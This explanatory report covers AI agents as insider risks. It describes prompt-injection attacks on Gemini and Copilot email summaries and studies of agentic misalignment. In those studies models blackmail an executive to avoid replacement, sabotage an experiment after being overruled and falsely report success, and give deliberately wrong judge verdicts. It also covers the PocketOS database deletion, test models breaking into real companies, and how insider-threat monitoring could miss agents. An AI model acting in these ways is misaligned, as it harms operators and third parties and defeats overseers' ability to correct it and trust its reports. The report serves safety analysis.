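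The main remedy is to delay automated updates. GitGuardian recommends waiting three to five days before a project accepts a new version, and Dependabot, Renovate and npm all now offer a setting for this. Even a one-day delay would have kept the malicious axios versions out of a project. The delay can also hold back genuine security fixes, unless the project exempts them. For AI agents, GitGuardian advises setting the delay in every installation tool on a computer, because an agent may pick one that the developers never use.

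### Trusting an account because it is labelled as a bot

In 2023, attackers used stolen access tokens to submit hundreds of malicious code changes disguised as the work of Dependabot, a trusted bot. Most targeted projects belonging to GitHub users in Indonesia. CNCF's *Fake Dependabot commits* records that project maintainers merged the changes. The malicious code stole the projects' secrets and any passwords that people typed into the affected websites.

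Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub projects had a similar assumption built in. By default, the software could change a project's code, so it was supposed to respond only to people who already had permission to do the same. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reports that this check let through any account labelled as a bot without looking up its permissions. The designers seem to have assumed that a project's administrators had approved any bot that appeared there, but anyone can register one.

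A stranger could therefore send Claude text where it was meant to receive only trusted text. Anthropic also used the software in the project where it was developed, so an attacker who succeeded there could have reached every other project that relied on the software. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing bot accounts by default. RyotaK says attackers exploited variants of some related configuration mistakes, including the one at Cline, but does not report any attack that used the bot label.

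This flaw was easier to fix than prompt injection because GitHub already had a record of what each account was permitted to do, and the software only had to check it.

### Messages

Employees learn to distrust unexpected emails, especially urgent ones about passwords. A summary written by the company's own assistant doesn't look like an email from a stranger. It appears in a Google or Microsoft panel, and people request it so they don't have to read the original.

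*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a flaw in Google's assistant that a researcher had reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find security problems in AI. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that Gemini would read but the recipient would not see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini followed the instructions and added a false security warning that appeared to come from Google. In the demonstration, Gemini told the user that their Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call.

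The attacker only needed to send the person an email. It did not have to contain a link or an attachment, which filters and cautious readers tend to look for. The warning appeared to come from Google, and many people who would ignore a stranger's warning might act on one from their email provider. The attack still depended on the person making the call and then giving something away.

Google said it had updated its models to recognise hidden instructions and block phishing links (Android Authority, *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked*, 2025). It also said it had not seen anyone use the trick in a real attack (Android Central, *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*). A month before the disclosure, Google (2025) had described a defence that removes suspicious links from Gmail summaries. That defence would not have stopped the demonstrated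 attack, which used a phone number, so protection against similar attacks depends largely on how well the updated models recognise hidden instructions.

In March 2026 the security company Permiso reported a similar problem in Microsoft Copilot, where text in an email could make Copilot add convincing security alerts to its summaries. The result depended on whether the user asked for the summary in Outlook or in Teams. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* noted that the findings did not indicate widespread use by attackers.

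Software can find the hidden text in the original email even if a reader cannot. Figueroa suggests that providers strip out invisible text before the model reads a message, and that security teams scan summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language. Opening the original email may not help a user much, because someone who believes that Google added the warning would not be surprised to see no warning there.

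### Do people believe an assistant more than the email?

Permiso argues that the main danger is "trust transfer", in which users treat an assistant's output as if the system itself had generated it. This concern is reasonable, but Permiso did not measure the effect. A direct test would be to show some people a false warning in an email and others the same warning in an assistant's summary, then compare how many in each group acted on it. The most similar experiments have tested other questions.

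*First Impressions* (2026) examined how people used AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews and would side with them if the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the stronger influence on their decisions about twice as often as they ranked it the stronger. Some were swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. If the same is true at work, asking employees whether they trust an assistant will understate its effect on them. The study did not involve email or any attempt to deceive.

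In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied deception by asking 303 people, recruited online, to carry out realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One email agent, for example, leaked private information in its replies. When participants had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% reported noticing anything unusual. The figure was 20% with a constant reminder on screen and 25% with an alert that interrupted the task.

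These results suggest that most people do not notice when an agent is working against them, even with help. The exact differences between the warnings are less certain because the paper reports group sizes inconsistently, as about 100 people in each of three groups in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The study also had no comparison group that received the same false material without an agent, so it cannot show whether the agent made people more trusting or whether they would have missed the problem anyway.

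The best evidence that an AI assistant's verdict changes how people judge an email comes from a Microsoft trial of one of its own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional security analysts to decide which of 25 emails were malicious. Some saw an AI agent's verdict and reasoning for each email, and others worked without them. Bono deliberately made a few of the verdicts wrong. When the agent cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed it, compared with 17% of those working alone.

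The opposite error had no clear effect. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those who didn't see it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore supports the idea that an assistant can make people less careful about a dangerous email, but offers little support for the idea behind the Gemini demonstration, that people will believe an assistant's false alarm. However, a warning about a user's own password is quite different from a verdict on someone else's email.

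The analysts were also partly right to rely on the agent. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and those who saw its verdicts were better at recognising harmless emails. Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they will usually agree with it. Microsoft's product already closes the reports it classifies as harmless, so no analyst sees the emails it wrongly clears.

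## Could an agent misuse its position without any attacker?

In the cases described so far, someone outside the organisation wanted the harm to happen, but agents have also caused harm when nobody had interfered with them. Most of the public cases from 2026 were mistakes or involved agents that pursued an assigned task with too little care for the consequences. The evidence that an agent might work towards a goal nobody gave it comes almost entirely from simulations.

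An audit log can't show which of several reasons led an agent to skip a safeguard. Suppose the hypothetical payment agent skipped the clerk's phone call when no fraudster was involved. It may not have been told that the company required the call. It may have known this but put the Friday deadline first. Or it may have been pursuing a goal the company never gave it, such as keeping this supplier in business.

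The remedy depends on whether the agent made a mistake, acted recklessly or pursued a goal of its own. An agent that made a mistake needs better information. A reckless agent may already have had that information, so giving it more may not help. If the agent pursued its own goal, the company also has reason to doubt the agent's reports about the rest of its work.

### What evidence would tell them apart?

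Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces, judge a case by what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, sorts real incidents on two scales: how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was. Taken together, these suggest what an investigator should look for:

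| | Mistake | Recklessness | Unassigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the action served | The assigned task | The assigned task | Something else |
| What the agent had seen | No clear sign of harm | Signs of harm, which it discounted | Often a clear picture of the harm |
| Effect of a clearer warning | It stops | It may continue | It may continue, or try another way |
| What it reports afterwards | What it believes happened | Usually what it did | Possibly a false account |

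No single row is enough to decide a case. For example, an agent may give a false account of an honest mistake, and an agent with its own goal may be open about it.

Investigators can rerun an AI agent from a saved point in its work, which they can't do with a human employee. They can change one piece of evidence and let the model continue from there many times. If it stops whenever the evidence of harm is clear, the original action looks more like a mistake. This test requires access to the same model and a full record of what the agent read and wrote, so account logs alone are not enough.

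The model's written reasoning is useful but may not reflect what produced the action. Explanations it gives afterwards need even more caution, because they can change with the wording of the question.

### Mistakes at Meta and PocketOS

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed an internal AI agent's advice and exposed a large amount of sensitive data to colleagues. *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026) reports that an employee had asked for guidance. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes the query as routine and reports that the agent's proposed steps made company and user data visible to staff who would not normally have access. The exposure lasted about two hours and triggered a "Sev 1" alert, Meta's label for a major internal security incident. Meta confirmed the incident and said the data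 did not leak outside the company.

The agent's advice was the trusted channel here. The engineer had the necessary access and used it because the agent's answer seemed sound, so a log of the change could well show only the engineer's name. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, calls the agent "rogue" and describes it as acting without approval. In both news accounts, though, a person carried out the steps that exposed the data. Neither account suggests that the agent was seeking the data or pursuing any other goal, and bad advice is enough to explain the exposure.

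On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its recent backups without any attacker directing it. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, according to the AI Incident Database. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the data at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

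The agent used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed such a deletion. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted everything in nine seconds. According to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, PocketOS's founder said there was no confirmation step and nothing confined the token to one environment. The company had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost reservations and sign-ups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data from off-site backups and patched its safeguards.

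*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the account by the founder, Crane, adds in its subtitle that the agent "confessed in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to take the details with a grain of salt, because some of them come from the chatbot. This caution is justified, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, often an apologetic one, whether or not it matches what happened. The confession is therefore much weaker evidence than the deletion and the token.

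The OECD's entry treats the deletion as a mistake the agent made after misinterpreting a routine task. That is probably the best single label, since the agent was apparently trying to complete its assigned work. But the case is close to recklessness, because the agent used a powerful credential that nobody had given it for the job to delete data it could not restore. To classify the case more firmly, an investigator would need to know what the agent had seen about the volume's contents before it acted.

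Crane blamed "systemic failures" by the AI and hosting providers, according to *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tighter limits on the token would have prevented this deletion regardless of the agent's reasons.

### Recklessness: tests that reached real companies

The most detailed public evidence on recklessness is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). It examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability.

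The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. In each, the model had to break into a target computer in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. An outside company ran the environment, which according to Anthropic was Irregular. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

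The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
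- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. It searched for the target elsewhere, broke into unrelated companies' systems, and stopped after recognising the name of a real business.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. This happened in four separate runs, though the one that Anthropic studied most closely was the most aggressive.
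- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise. Another misconfiguration prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outsider's system.

Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It missed the fourth, which was discovered in August when staff were gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

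When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. In their reasoning, the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real companies by mistake. By September Anthropic had decided that this was too generous. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task even when this could cause harm. The new assessment came from a closer reading of the models' reasoning and from experiments, not from any change in the record of what they did.

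### What the models did with evidence that the systems were real

The first experiment checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

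The researchers then returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. If the original action had been a simple mistake, better evidence should have made the model go ahead much less often.

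Some warnings did change Mythos 5's behaviour. When the researchers added a line stating explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to do so. When a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. It seems to have kept going because of what it was already doing.

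Opus 4.7 failed differently. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so further evidence that it was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was read-only. A direct instruction from the user cut the share to zero. Without these prompts, the model's reasoning had hardly ever addressed permission.

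The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It eventually decided to stop, but when Anthropic replayed the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote its instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Giving agents an acceptable way to fail may be a simple part of the remedy.

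Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. These findings distinguish the incidents from cases where an agent pursues a goal of its own. The evidence about what the models did is stronger than the evidence about whether their statements were honest. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that try to read a model's internal activity also gave some sign of doubts missing from its written reasoning, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

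### How far do the incidents apply inside a company?

These agents acted much as outside hackers would, rather than exploiting trust within their own organisation. They had no accounts or standing at the companies they entered. The incidents are evidence of how models behave when a task goes wrong, but they provide little evidence of how well a trusted position would conceal such behaviour.

Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are active. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's commentary for the security company Sophos, takes a similar view. A week earlier, McKerchar had commented on a case in which an OpenAI test agent reached the live systems of Hugging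 Face, a company that hosts AI models, calling it "more of a containment story than an attacker story".

That explains how the models got out, but not what they did afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. A company's own agent is in a similar position, since it can already reach real systems without a misconfiguration.

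Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. It also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from these figures.

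### Unassigned goals: the 2025 study of simulated companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether 16 models would act against the organisation that deployed them. Those models are now well behind the most capable ones available, but the study set the pattern for later work.

Each model played an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's email and send messages without human approval. In the best-known scenario, Alex had been told to serve American interests, but the company was moving towards a more global outlook. Some emails revealed that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared the new outlook, and others that the executive was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the only way for Alex to protect its goal.

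Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models rarely did, including GPT-4o (15%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick never did with this version of the prompt.

In another scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor and received a request for confidential blueprints from someone claiming to represent a rival company. The rival supposedly shared Alex's goal, and nobody was threatening to replace Alex. Every model leaked the blueprints in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others.

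In one run that came close to laundering, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about his affair instead of blackmailing him. It posed as an automated company security system and cited a company policy that did not exist. An employee making the same accusation might have faced questions about motive, but an automated notice appears to have none.

The researchers had told Alex to serve American interests, so a model that leaked documents for that purpose was taking an assigned goal to a harmful extreme, not pursuing one that nobody gave it. A better test is the version in which Alex had no special goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero. GPT-4.1's blackmail apparently depended on the conflict with its instructions, while most of Opus 4's did not. Anthropic could not tell how far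 this reflected a drive for self-preservation, a belief that the company would be worse off without Alex, or suspicion of the setup.

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the models behaved properly, apart from one leak by Llama 4 Maverick in 100 runs. Explicit instructions not to misuse personal information or disclose secrets reduced the misconduct but did not stop it. With both the threat and the conflict present, the instructions lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its rate of leaking documents from 96% to 75%.

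### Were the scenarios too contrived?

The obvious objection is that the models misbehaved because the researchers had left them no other way forward. Anthropic acknowledged much of this. Real workplaces offer more options than blackmail or failure. The emails also placed the affair beside the threat of replacement, which may have prompted the models to use the affair for blackmail. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They knew of no such behaviour in real use.

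Anthropic bases its reply on an experiment in which its researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. On this evidence, artificial scenarios might make misbehaviour look less common than it would be in reality.

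This answers the suggestion that the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, but it does not show that the scenario is likely. Anthropic noted that a model's stated belief may differ from whatever influenced its action. The control runs support the more modest conclusion that these models did not look for opportunities to cause harm, but often took one when the researchers closed off the alternatives.

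The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had traced the behaviour partly to science fiction in which AI systems rebel when people try to switch them off, and had added training material explaining the principles behind good conduct. Anthropic has since reported much lower rates of misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues.

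### Results on 2026 models

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the people and systems around each agent. The researchers closely read the most revealing records, then usually ran each scenario 20 times per model to estimate how often the behaviour occurred.

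In one scenario, the agent worked on an AI company's research team and had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead had heard the objection and decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In the main example, it reported a successful run that had changed nothing, and admitted this only after the project lead asked direct questions.

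This is the clearest of the 2026 examples of an agent misusing its position. The fictional team treated Gemini as its technical lead in practice and had no obvious reason to doubt a routine report from it. Before acting, Gemini considered in its reasoning how colleagues would react to open resistance, which is hard to reconcile with a mistake or careless pursuit of the assigned task.

The other models rarely acted secretly. Kimi K2.6 did so in one run, and the remaining ten models never did in 200 runs. Many did interfere openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. An agent that interferes openly has also exceeded its authority, but its colleagues can see what happened and reverse it.

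A second set of experiments tested models as judges of other models' work. Companies use such judges to select training data and decide which incidents a person should review, so a false verdict can directly affect those decisions. The judge had to mark whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every case the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time when told in the prompt that a correct answer would help train future models not to refuse. When the prompt reversed that consequence, the model's error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

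The judges assessed the same records each time, so ordinary error cannot explain most of the difference. They sometimes acknowledged the correct answer in their written reasoning before giving the wrong one. A stricter definition of the task reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model usually refused to give a verdict. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a wrong verdict because the company knows it still needs an answer.

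Agents also acted without permission for reasons that many people would share. In a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a company founder hide a payment, but in another run it warned the investors from the founder's laptop, even though the founder had told it to stop. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company was misreporting a safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter, it helped a hesitant employee raise the issue with outsiders, who saw only a researcher's question and not the agent's part in it. Such actions are unsafe even when the motive is good, because the agent may be wrong about the facts.

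These rates are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, and because the judging experiments used subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion of a test caused the sabotage.

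The closest real-world example that Lynch and colleagues cite is the "MJ Rathbun" incident. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer. This looks like retaliation, but the agent was still trying to get its code accepted. Unless we know what its operator had told it to do, it is hard to tell whether the agent was pursuing an unassigned goal or pursuing an assigned one extremely recklessly.

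### How great is the risk? Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. The previous report rated it very low, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The ratings do not cover smaller losses, so an incident like the one at PocketOS does not contradict either.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly, and it expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour, partly because of its experience with earlier models and its tests of current ones. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects safeguards such as monitoring its own agents and restricting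 what they can access to stop most of the resulting catastrophic harm.

The report also describes how this case could fail. Models might have stronger covert abilities than the tests show, or gain them suddenly as they grow. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Some misalignment might appear only in situations that nobody has tried.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with the low rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic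 left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during publication. Anthropic has signed a separate agreement that gives METR much wider access to records and staff for an investigation of the hacking incidents.

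The two organisations therefore agree on the rating but disagree about how much evidence supports it. If the rating rests mainly on limited capability, as METR believes, the case for it will weaken as models improve unless the other evidence gets better. The Mythos 5 incident partly supports METR's doubts about that other evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not warn it of misalignment this severe, because it had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one to its tests.

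## Can insider-threat monitoring detect a misused agent?

Insider-threat monitoring can detect some misuse of an AI agent, but how well it does so depends heavily on the information available. A record of which account did what is often not enough, because a misused agent does the same kinds of things as one being used properly. Monitoring that also covers what the agent read and wrote is more likely to detect misuse. Both kinds of monitoring often raise an alert only after the action has been completed.

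*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Organisations trust people by giving them access to things of value. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on applying personnel security to AI, argues that the same definition works if "entity" replaces "person". The definition fits a misaligned agent better than a deceived one, which has not betrayed anybody, but a company needs to detect both.

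### How companies monitor their staff

Monitoring begins with logs that record when each account signs in, which device it uses, which files it opens and what it sends outside the company. Software collects these logs in one place and links the accounts that belong to the same person.

The software then learns each account's normal pattern, or baseline, usually over several weeks. A payroll clerk might sign in from one city during office hours and open about 30 staff records a day. The software also compares the clerk with others in similar jobs. Every payroll clerk is busy at the end of the tax year, so a rise in activity across the group is less suspicious than a rise in one clerk's activity.

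Next, the software scores departures from the baseline. A single late sign-in adds little to the clerk's score, but a late sign-in from a new device, followed by the download of 3,000 staff records, adds a lot. Once the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm and an analyst investigates. If the analyst can't find an innocent explanation, such as an audit, the company may suspend the account and question the clerk.

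Much of insider-threat monitoring is not technical. Employers check references and criminal records before hiring, and for sensitive jobs they may also look into debts. Managers watch for grievances and money trouble, and colleagues report behaviour that worries them. This information helps analysts interpret the logs. For example, 3,000 downloads by a clerk are more suspicious if the clerk resigned the day before.

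### Which parts carry over to an agent?

Logs, baselines and scores all have counterparts for agents. The tests that developers run before releasing a model are roughly equivalent to vetting, although a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Monitoring can sometimes catch what those tests miss. In its alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic described a model that it had deliberately trained to put flaws in code, but only under certain conditions. The company's alignment audit failed to detect the problem, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

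Investigators will usually find little evidence of motive. An agent has no debts, resignation date or life outside work in which a grievance might show. A misaligned agent may have its own goal, but investigators can look for it only in the agent's work and in tests. If an outsider has deceived the agent, the motive is that outsider's, and the company doesn't know them.

Reports from colleagues, which help detect human insider threats, also work in part for agents. Anthropic considers them an important form of monitoring because its staff know the mistakes its models commonly make and usually review the models' work. This protection is weakest where people have stopped checking an agent's work, which is also where the agent is most useful as a trusted channel for harmful actions.

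### Why most alarms would be false

Harmful actions are rare, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company logs 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If its detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 correct alerts.

On an average day, the detector will flag 9.9 harmful actions (99% of 10) and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 999,990), so only about 1% of the roughly 1,010 alarms are real. If each alarm takes an analyst five minutes, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours of work a day, which requires more than ten full-time analysts.

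Catching more of the harmful actions would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all ten would still raise 1,000 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about one harmless action in 100,000, a hundredth of the current rate.

A second check can help much more, provided that it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows what happens when the company applies a second check to every alarm:

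| Second check | Harmful actions still flagged | Harmless actions still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Independent and equally accurate | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Independent, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 8.9 | 50 | 15% |
| Equally accurate, but half of the first detector's false alarms always fool it too | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

The last row shows the risk of buying two products that read the same logs. If a harmless action looks suspicious in the log, both products may well flag it. A phone call to the employee or supplier is a more independent check, because it draws on evidence that the log does not contain.

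Using one language model to check another raises a similar concern, especially if both are copies of the same model. Anthropic ran a few small tests of whether a model would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself and found nothing concerning. But the company acknowledged that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that it had relied mainly on automatic grading.

The calculation also treats each action separately, while an attack often takes several. A detector that catches only half of harmful actions still has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of five, if its misses are independent. Anthropic relies on a version of this argument, expecting that a misaligned model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, which would give the company several chances to notice. The argument is weaker when the detector misses every step for the same reason, and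 it does not help when a single payment is enough to cause the harm.

### Is an agent more like an employee or a customer?

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two ways companies protect themselves. One is to restrain customers, mostly with fixed, automated limits. For example, Facebook's software should never show a user a stranger's private messages, whatever the user types into a post.

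Engineers need much broader access than customers to do their jobs, so companies rely on other people to check them. A second engineer may have to approve a sensitive command or review new code before it goes live. This is practical because a company has far fewer engineers than customers. Engineers also can't keep testing the checks for weaknesses, because anyone caught doing so may be fired or arrested.

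The essay argues that AI agents combine the difficult parts of both problems, because they need an engineer's broad access and, like customers, outnumber the people who could check their work. It suggests that security teams at AI companies are probably planning to treat agents as outsiders and give them only small, carefully restricted interfaces, and that this will probably fail once agents do an engineer's whole job.

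The weakest step is the assumption that agents need such broad access, which the author presents as a guess. Several readers disputed it in the comments. One thought a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with no more than 20% of the access. Others suggested splitting the work between agents with different permissions, as companies already do with staff. The reply was that a single agent doing the whole job is cheaper and will probably work better, so companies will be tempted to build one, and monitoring matters most if they do.

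A company that fires one of 100 developers loses about 1% of its team, but if it catches one of 100 agents misbehaving and all of them run on the same model, any fix to the model affects all 100. This makes the remedy more disruptive, but the company can also learn something about every other copy from that one discovery.

### What makes agents harder to watch

A baseline works best when a job stays roughly the same. A general-purpose agent may correct a spreadsheet in the morning and search ten years of contracts in the afternoon, because two people asked it for different things. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' logs, notes that some behaviour is abnormal only given the task. Opening the contracts is fine if someone asked for a contract review, but suspicious if the task was to correct a spreadsheet.

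Many companies may not have a usable baseline for normal agent behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that detecting gradual changes in an agent's behaviour requires records of what was normal across many sessions, which current software for running agents does not keep. Even good records would not reveal a hidden flaw in the model that has no effect until a particular trigger appears. A planned upgrade to a new model could also suddenly change the agent's behaviour and make the old baseline misleading.

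Comparison with peers also relies on most of the group behaving properly. That is a reasonable assumption for 20 payroll clerks, but 20 copies of the same model may all respond to the same situation in the same wrong way, and then none of them will stand out.

Agents can act faster than people can investigate them. A 2026 Ponemon Institute report found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, according to *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs by Anthropic, which sells agents. In that time, an agent making 40 payments a day would make nearly 2,700. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, too quickly for any human investigation to prevent the loss.

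An agent that acts under a user's name also distorts the baseline of that user's normal activity. When an employee starts using one, the account may open hundreds of files an hour, at any time of day. The first alarms will be false, and the analyst will probably raise the threshold to stop them. Someone could then steal files at the same rate without triggering an alarm. Giving the agent a separate identity would avoid this particular problem.

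### What makes them easier to watch

An agent can leave a much fuller record than a person does. A log may show that an employee opened a customer's file, but not which email prompted it or what the employee was thinking. The software around an agent can save everything the model read, the text it wrote and each action it requested, so a monitor can compare each action with the task. However, the model's written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading.

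Investigators can also replay an agent's work, as Anthropic did after its hacking incidents, instead of relying on interviews and whatever evidence remains.

Reading all of an employee's messages would be intrusive, and many countries limit it by law. An agent has no private life, but reading its transcripts can still intrude on the employees and customers whose words they contain. This creates a conflict over how long to keep the transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data for its most capable models, including for customers that previously had nothing stored. One reason is that attackers have used compromised accounts or keys to make its models attack the customers' own systems. Anthropic says it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

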